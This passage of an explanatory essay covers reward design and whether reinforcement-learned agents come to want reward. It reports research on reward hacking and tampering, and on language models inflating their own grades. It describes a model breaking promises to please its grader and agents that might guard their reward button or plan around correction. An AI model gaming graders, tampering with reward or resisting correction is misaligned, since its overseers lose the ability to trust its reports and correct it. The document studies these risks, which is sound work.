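Two separate updates therefore change the model exactly as much as one update with the sum. Keeping the scores separate helps only if the developer does something else with them before adding them, for example applying each score only to the part of the answer that earned it. Training on a correct but rude answer would then strengthen the working and weaken the rude opening line. This requires some way to tell which words earned which score.

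Another option is to scale the scores differently. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, the model writes several answers to the same question. The advantage of each answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. GDPO, a variant from 2026, does this calculation separately for each grader, adds the results, and then rescales the sums across the whole batch of questions. The table compares the two methods for a group of four answers, leaving out the final rescaling.

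| Answer | Correct | Polite | Advantage if summed first | Advantage if scaled separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

When the scores are scaled separately, the one correct answer gets more credit than the two polite ones, because correctness is rarer in this group. This helps if the model is neglecting a difficult skill, but it could also do harm, since a rare success isn't always important. The method doesn't help when every answer is either correct and rude or wrong and polite, because the two scaled scores are then exact opposites and every advantage is 0 again.

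Keeping the original scores, and not only their sums, also lets the developer change the weights later without grading every answer again. If the developer decides that correctness should count double, the first answer is worth 2 and the second is worth 1.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, use this in ValuePlanner, a household agent that uses a language model to plan and not to learn. The agent scores its plans on seven values, including achievement, stimulation and the security of its surroundings. A fixed list of weights, called a persona, combines the scores into one total, so changing the weights alone gives the agent a different character. As with the stew, an agent using a weighted sum can still pass over a plan that does moderately well on every value. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem slightly by giving less credit for repeating similar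 actions.

### Defining a goal and teaching it

If the developer values correctness and politeness equally, the two answers are equally good and should have the same reward. The sum is then the right definition of her goal, even though it gives an agent little help in learning. Abel and colleagues separate reward's role in defining the task from its role in providing a trail of "bread crumbs" that helps an agent learn it. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) also describes reward as both defining the goal and guiding the agent towards it.

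A reward of 1 for winning at chess defines the goal perfectly, but a program learns very little from it at first because it may play hundreds of games before winning one. A designer could add a small reward for each captured piece, but the program might then delay a win to capture more pieces. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because its extra rewards cancel out over the course of a game. Most added rewards don't cancel out, so the program can learn to pursue them instead of winning.

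Rewards for curiosity carry this risk. Yu and colleagues give a common formula for combining a reward from the task with one for exploration:

r = λ · r_curiosity + (1 − λ) · r_task

Suppose λ is 0.2 and a robot gets a task reward of 1 for leaving a maze, which ends the task and is worth 0.8 after weighting. It also gets a curiosity reward of 0.5 for every step on which it sees something new, which is worth 0.1 after weighting. With γ at 0.9, seeing something new on every step forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9), or 1. A robot standing at the exit therefore gets more total reward by never leaving. Curiosity rewards usually fade as a place becomes familiar, so the robot gets stuck only if something keeps supplying novelty, such as a screen showing random images.

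Abel and colleagues compared two rewards for one task. An agent had to cross a small grid with a fire in it, and on 35% of its moves it slipped sideways. They wanted it to follow either of two very cautious policies, in which an agent next to the fire aims in a safe direction and relies on slipping to make progress. With a reward designed for exactly these policies, the agent learned one of them quickly. With the usual reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned more slowly and ended up behaving slightly differently, so the usual reward defined a slightly different task. The comparison favours the designed reward, though, because its designers already knew which policies they wanted.

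In animals, the standard of success differs more from the teaching signals. Vamplew and colleagues accept that natural selection works by a single measure, reproductive success. But a squirrel gets no signal that tracks how many descendants it leaves. It learns from tastes, pains, warmth and company, which helped its ancestors reproduce. One number could therefore summarize well why squirrels have the drives they do, even if no squirrel's brain adds those drives together.

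## Whether agents shaped by reward come to want it

Natural selection shaped squirrels to reproduce without making reproduction their goal, and pleasure and reward might likewise shape agents that want something other than these. Even if pleasure strengthens whatever leads to it, we would need separate evidence to conclude that pleasure is what everyone ultimately wants.

Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, separates two theories that often share a name. Inferential hedonism, a theory about the content of desires, holds that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and freedom from pain, and want other things because they believe those things will lead to these. Reinforcement hedonism, a theory about the mechanism that maintains desires, holds that people can ultimately want anything, including someone else's good, but that a desire lasts only if pleasure accompanies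 it.

Suppose a father visits his sick daughter every evening and usually comes home feeling better. An inferential hedonist says he goes because he expects to feel better. A reinforcement hedonist says he goes because he wants her to have company, and that the good feeling sustains this desire. More frequent visits after pleasant evenings would fit both theories. To distinguish them, we could offer him a pill to take instead of visiting, which would give him the same feeling and remove any guilt but leave his daughter without company. If he refuses it, the feeling is probably not his goal.

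Garson finds support for reinforcement hedonism in the work of Anthony Dickinson, who helped develop the devaluation test for habits. Dickinson let a rat drink sugar water and made it sick a few hours later. The rat kept seeking sugar water. When it tasted some again, it immediately felt sick and quickly lost interest. In Dickinson's theory, feelings connect an animal's goals to the needs of its body. In this case, nausea lowered the value of the rat's goal, the sugar water.

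An inferential hedonist could say that the rat expected pleasure and was wrong. Garson accepts this, so he needs a separate argument against inferential hedonism and takes one from Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson. They argue that a parent who simply wants her child to be well is more reliable than one who cares for the child only because she believes doing so will please her, since the second parent would stop if she lost that belief. Stephen Stich replies that the belief could be too deeply rooted to lose. Garson answers that even such a belief is an extra part that can fail. This makes inferential hedonism somewhat less likely, but evolution doesn't always find the most reliable design.

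Garson admits he can't show that pleasure is the only thing that maintains desires. Addiction is a reason to doubt that it is, because a drug can apparently strengthen a user's desire for it while the pleasure of taking it fades.

### A robot that puts away trash

Computer scientists often describe a reinforcement-learning agent as trying to maximize reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this confuses what shapes an agent with what it pursues. In the policy-gradient update, reward appears only in the advantage, which scales the change in each weight. The policy doesn't have to receive the reward as an input or contain any estimate of it.

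In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. While the robot works, its network processes images of trash, the can and its own arm. Each press strengthens the computations that led to that success, such as one that moves the arm towards any trash in the middle of the camera's view.

Later the robot learns what the button does and could press it itself. Doing so would make it more likely to press the button again, but its training has given it no reason to want that. Its decisions depend on where the trash is. If it cares about clearing up trash, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, because enough presses would make it care about the button and let the trash pile up. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped to produce the essay, adds that the robot might want to guard the button so that nobody could change its goals,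 in which case it would be seizing control of its reward in order to keep clearing up trash.

Turner argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward doesn't particularly favour agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If the robot gets a reward exactly when trash reaches the can, an agent that wants trash in the can does as well in training as an agent that wants reward. If the can is also the only red object in the room, an agent that wants to carry trash to red objects does equally well.

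Mathematicians have proved that some learning methods eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner argues that the conditions of these proofs don't hold in the real world. The proofs require the learner to try every action, and a robot that tried each one even once would soon destroy itself. If the proofs applied to people, he says, our learning algorithms would make us cross the world to try cocaine.

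The robot could discover the button by accident, without trying everything. If it bumps into the button on one step in a thousand, the chance of at least one press is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, in the first thousand steps, and more than 99% in the first five thousand. Each press would reinforce pressing. Turner recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot understands what the button does, so his conclusion depends on how people set up the training as well as on the learning rule.

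Turner also expects intelligent agents to have some weaker interest in reward, as people seem to. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating a pizza over the pizza itself if they could have only one, unless they were very hungry.

### Agents that do pursue reward

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. Programmers have designed some other systems to choose actions by predicted reward. For example, a language model can write several answers to a question, and a second network, trained to predict people's ratings, then picks the one with the highest predicted rating. The game-playing program AlphaZero searches ahead for moves that are likely to win.

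Predicted reward can still differ from actual reward. Byrnes (2025) points out in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that agents of this kind usually judge a plan by a learned value function. Rewards train that function, so its judgments mostly match the rewards in familiar situations, but they can differ for a plan the agent has never tried. Many people avoid a highly addictive drug, even though taking it would be very rewarding, because becoming an addict seems bad to them now. Some people with an alcohol problem take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and so in effect change their own reward function to match their values.

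Another objection is that a model-free method can train a network that tracks reward by itself. Suppose a network chooses between two levers. The left lever gives 1 point on 80% of pulls and the right on 20%, but occasionally these odds swap. A simple network that receives no information about past rewards learns to pull the left lever, and after a swap it keeps doing so until further training slowly changes its weights.

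A network that remembers its recent choices and rewards can learn to do better. Suppose the chance that the levers have just swapped is 1 in 100, so the odds are 1 to 99. A failure on the left is four times as likely after a swap (80%) as without one (20%), so each consecutive failure multiplies the odds by four. After three failures the odds are 64 to 99, and after four they are 256 to 99, or about a 72% chance of a swap. A well-trained network would then move to the right lever without changing its weights.

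This refutes the idea that model-free training can only produce fixed responses. It doesn't show that the network values reward above everything else, because the task contains nothing else to value. The network could be using the rewards only as information about which lever is better.

### When the idea of reward arrives

Whether a person or machine comes to want the reward signal itself may depend on when it learns that the signal exists. Byrnes suggests that the brain gives most of the credit for a prediction error to whatever came to mind about half a second earlier. For the child in the kitchen, that is the sight of the sweet or the thought of eating it, and the reward signal comes too late to get much of the credit.

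A person may learn about her reward signal too late for the idea of it to gain value. Suppose eating a sweet brings a reward of 1, and she already expects it, so her prediction error is zero. If a biology teacher then tells her that certain neurons fire whenever she eats something sweet, the idea of those neurons gains no value. Rats in the blocking experiments likewise learned little about a second cue when the first already predicted the outcome.

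Neither effect protects her completely. If she often thinks "this will feel good" just before she eats, the reward strengthens that thought too, and she may start to choose things for the feeling. Byrnes therefore expects mild hedonism to be common. He expects pure hedonism to be extremely rare, because everything except the feeling would have to lose its value.

Any protection that a person's existing values provide weakens once she has triggered the reward signal directly. Suppose an electrode can deliver a reward of 10. Before she first uses it, she judges the plan by those values and may find it repellent. If the learning rate is 0.5, one use raises the value of pressing the switch from 0 to 5, far above the value of a sweet. Olds's rats discovered the current by pressing a lever, so they never had to decide about it in advance.

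In AI research, wireheading means getting reward by interfering with how it is measured instead of doing the task. Language models differ from the child because they read a great deal about training, grading and AI systems that cheat before a developer gives them any reward. If a model then happens to work out what a grader wants, and its answer scores well, training can strengthen that way of reasoning. Turner now accepts this point and considers the pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022.

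Turner doesn't accept reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, as proof that the model wants reward. A model asked to write a program may insert the answers that the tests check for, but it may have learned only to make tests pass. Turner wants to see a model that, after ordinary training, gives up the task for a higher reward more than 70% of the time across many kinds of task, and that also interferes with the reward signal. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic nudged a model towards such tampering, and it changed its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But Turner's standard could miss a model that cares a great deal about reward and leaves the signal alone because it expects someone to notice.

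An agent's interest in its scorer can be just as ambiguous. If an agent breaks into another computer system during a test to learn how its scorer works, it may value a high score for its own sake, or it may have learned that knowing the scoring rules helps it finish tasks.

### Grading one's own work

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) gave two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, control of their own reward. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic or summarized news articles in one sentence. Africa and Ting trained them for 500 rounds with REINFORCE.

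The training had three versions. In the control, the reward was an outside score of the model's answer. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward.

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, it was soon giving itself about 0.95 out of 1. The summaries scored about 0.05 on a measure of similarity to a reference summary, compared with about 0.20 in the control version. The average self-grade exceeded the average real score by 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by 0.55 when it had no effect, so part of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. Inflation was smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20. In arithmetic, Mistral gave itself high grades but still got about 75% of the answers right.

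The researchers also proved that a reward-maximizing agent in this position should always inflate its grade. Suppose an honest answer earns at most 0.2, an inflated grade always earns 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Inflating every time is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Being honest once and then inflating is worth at most 0.2 + 0.9 × 10, or 9.2.

The proof describes the best policy for getting reward, and the experiment shows that training can lead to it, but neither shows that the models wanted reward. Turner's account predicts that writing a high grade, like any other rewarded action, will become more common even in a model with no idea of what reward is. The poor summaries are also unsurprising, since the reward didn't depend on them. Africa and Ting warn that larger models might behave differently, and that inflating a grade is a very simple kind of tampering.

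### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To find out whether a model acts on its idea of reward, researchers have to change that idea and see whether its behaviour changes too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this at Apollo Research and OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained copies of a model on invented documents about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and in another's, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership values finishing the task.

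The researchers used documents because a capable model may recognize a claim in its instructions as a test. In one example, a model said it would side with the users because that was what graders would reward.

Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from two points in a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. In the test, the model had promised something to a supervisor and could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with about 300 trials for each figure.

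| Version of the model | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version followed the grader in both columns. If it had followed the leadership, it would have broken more promises in the right-hand column, where the leadership wanted the task finished. The gap between the columns grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

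In the earlier version, both sets of documents had the side effect of making the model break far fewer promises than it had before reading them, probably because they drew attention to honesty. This makes the individual percentages hard to interpret, but it should affect the difference between the columns less.

The researchers also used trivial preferences, such as whether code should have single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of the model sided with the grader more often on average. The results changed much less during training when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the company's leadership, so the model had not simply become more willing to believe documents.

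In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points in a version trained in reward hacking.

These results are much better evidence of reward-seeking than inflated grades, because the copies differed only in their beliefs about what the grader and the other authority wanted, and their behaviour tended to follow the grader. They also count against Turner's expectation that any interest in reward would stay secondary, at least in these tests. But the model never interfered with the reward signal, so it didn't meet his later standard. The definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that wants it in order to avoid being changed. The second kind would have no reason to please a grader that had lost its power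 over the model.

The same reward can also teach different things depending on what a model has been told. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training on reward hacking made models misbehave in unrelated situations. Telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable, a technique called "inoculation prompting", partly reduced this effect. This makes sense if reward strengthens the reasoning behind an action, because a model that has permission to insert the test answers is practising obedience rather than cheating.

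### Reward as evidence

In reinforcement learning, reward both trains the agent and serves as its goal. In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx argues that in people and animals, different things play these two roles. If our goal were simple inborn signals such as sweetness, we would value science and love only as ways to get such signals, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. If reward were instead the achievement of goals we acquire, such as seeing our children flourish, we would have to explain how we acquired them, since learning a goal seems to require already having one.

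De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about what he calls basic value, which the mind tries to estimate and pursue. He compares them with signals from the eye, which we use to judge how far away a tree is. That judgement is about the tree, not the eye. Other evidence can change an estimate of value too. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

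A small calculation shows why such an agent would have no reason to wirehead. Suppose a drink is equally likely to be nourishing, with a basic value of 1, or useless, with a value of 0. A nourishing drink tastes sweet 90% of the time and a useless one 10% of the time. If the drink tastes sweet, the chance that it is nourishing rises from 50% to 90%. Now suppose the agent presses a button that makes everything taste sweet. Sweetness is then certain whether or not the drink is nourishing, so the chance stays at 50% and the agent gains nothing by pressing the button.

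This works only if the agent considers where the signal came from. De Font-Reaulx shows that ordinary temporal-difference learning can also find the right values if the signals are correct on average. But that rule ignores the source of a signal. If the learning rate is 0.5, one press of the button raises the stored value of pressing from 0 to 0.5. An agent that can reason but also learns by this rule could understand that the sweetness is fake and still be drawn to the button.

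It is also unclear what makes a signal misleading. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind and doesn't claim that anything in the world corresponds to it. In his example, a man called Kurt pursues holiness, and we can explain his actions even if nothing is holy. But in that case there is no fact about holiness for a false signal to hide. The comparison with sight is more convincing for food, where a signal can be wrong about what the body needs.

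### Agents that choose their own goals

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, starts from the fact that people often invent goals for themselves, as children do in play. In his model, the agent chooses a goal and gives itself a reward of 1 at every step on which it is there. To choose between goals, it uses the expected sum of its future prediction errors:

U = V − V̂

V is the value the agent would actually get by pursuing the goal, and V̂ is the value it currently predicts. The formula is simple because the intermediate predictions cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping. The agent looks for goals that will turn out better than it predicts.

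With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that makes its present position its goal gets a reward of 1 on every step, for a discounted total of 10. If the exit of a new maze is five steps away and the agent can stay there once it arrives, reaching it is worth 0.9⁵ × 10, or 5.9. Gershman also considers a mixed score, wV + (1 − w)U, where w is the weight on ordinary value.

| Goal | V | V̂ | U | Mixed score, w = 0.5 | Mixed score, w = 0.8 |
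|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Reach the exit of a new maze | 5.9 | 1 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Reach an exit that doesn't exist | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

An agent that wanted only value would stay put forever, while one that follows U goes to the maze and loses interest once it can predict the result. Following U also makes it harder for the agent to deceive itself, because if it called every place rewarding, it would soon learn to predict that reward and U would fall to 0. But an agent that also gives enough weight to ordinary value will still stay put.

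The agent could also cheat by refusing to learn. Gershman replies that slower learning would reduce value, which is true when a task takes skill, but staying put takes none. An agent that kept its prediction for staying put at 1 would score 10 − 1 = 9 for doing nothing, much like Daswani and Leike's agent that stays happy by always expecting the worst.

Some animal behaviour fits the theory. In a 1974 experiment, pigeons preferred an option that gave food half the time to one that always gave it, but only if coloured lights told them in advance whether food was coming. Gershman explains this by saying that the pigeons expected too little, so the good news brought a positive prediction error. In his account, people avoid medical tests because they expect too much. These explanations are plausible, but to test them, researchers would have to measure the expectations separately.

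The theory changes what wanting reward means. Gershman's agent sets its own rewards, so it has no fixed reward to want. But it pursues its own prediction errors, and in that sense it is built to want a learning signal, unlike Turner's robot.

### Rewards that users can adjust

Silver and Sutton, who both co-wrote *Reward is enough*, discuss agents that learn mostly from their own experience in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They suggest that people could direct these agents with rewards based on the consequences of the agents' actions. An expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it can reward only what experts already understand, but someone who eats the cake can report whether it tasted good, even if no expert would have recommended the recipe.

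No single measurement would suit every user, so Silver and Sutton propose a network that turns many measurements into one reward, based on the user's request. If a user asks the agent to improve her fitness, the reward might combine her heart rate, sleep and daily steps. She can also say how satisfied she is, and the network uses her feedback to adjust the reward that the agent pursues from moment to moment.

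Byrnes argues that a very capable agent of this kind would be dangerous. If it maximized the fitness reward, it could strap the user's step counter to a paint shaker or force her to exercise under threat of death. Adding her satisfaction to the reward would give the agent a reason to force her to say she was satisfied. He thinks adjusting the reward doesn't help if every reward the network can produce would lead to similar behavior.

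Silver said in an interview that an agent told to make paperclips could notice people's distress and change course before it did much harm. Developers already correct agents this way, by changing the reward and retraining them. Byrnes agrees that this works well today, but he expects it to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it.

Byrnes's examples assume that the agent would pursue the reward it receives, which Turner questions, but Byrnes doesn't rely entirely on that assumption. The agent's learned values might differ from the reward, as they do in people who avoid addictive drugs, but he sees no reason to expect the differences to make the agent kinder. This argument is stronger than the examples because it applies whether or not the agent comes to want reward, though it still depends on the agent becoming capable enough to resist correction. Byrnes also limits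 it to agents that get nearly all their motivation from reinforcement learning. He thinks the apparent kindness of today's language models is some evidence that they are kind, because they take most of their behaviour from human writing.

Byrnes believes that some reward function could produce a highly capable and compassionate agent, because some people are both. He has been trying to find out how the human brain rewards compassion, and he says nobody yet knows.
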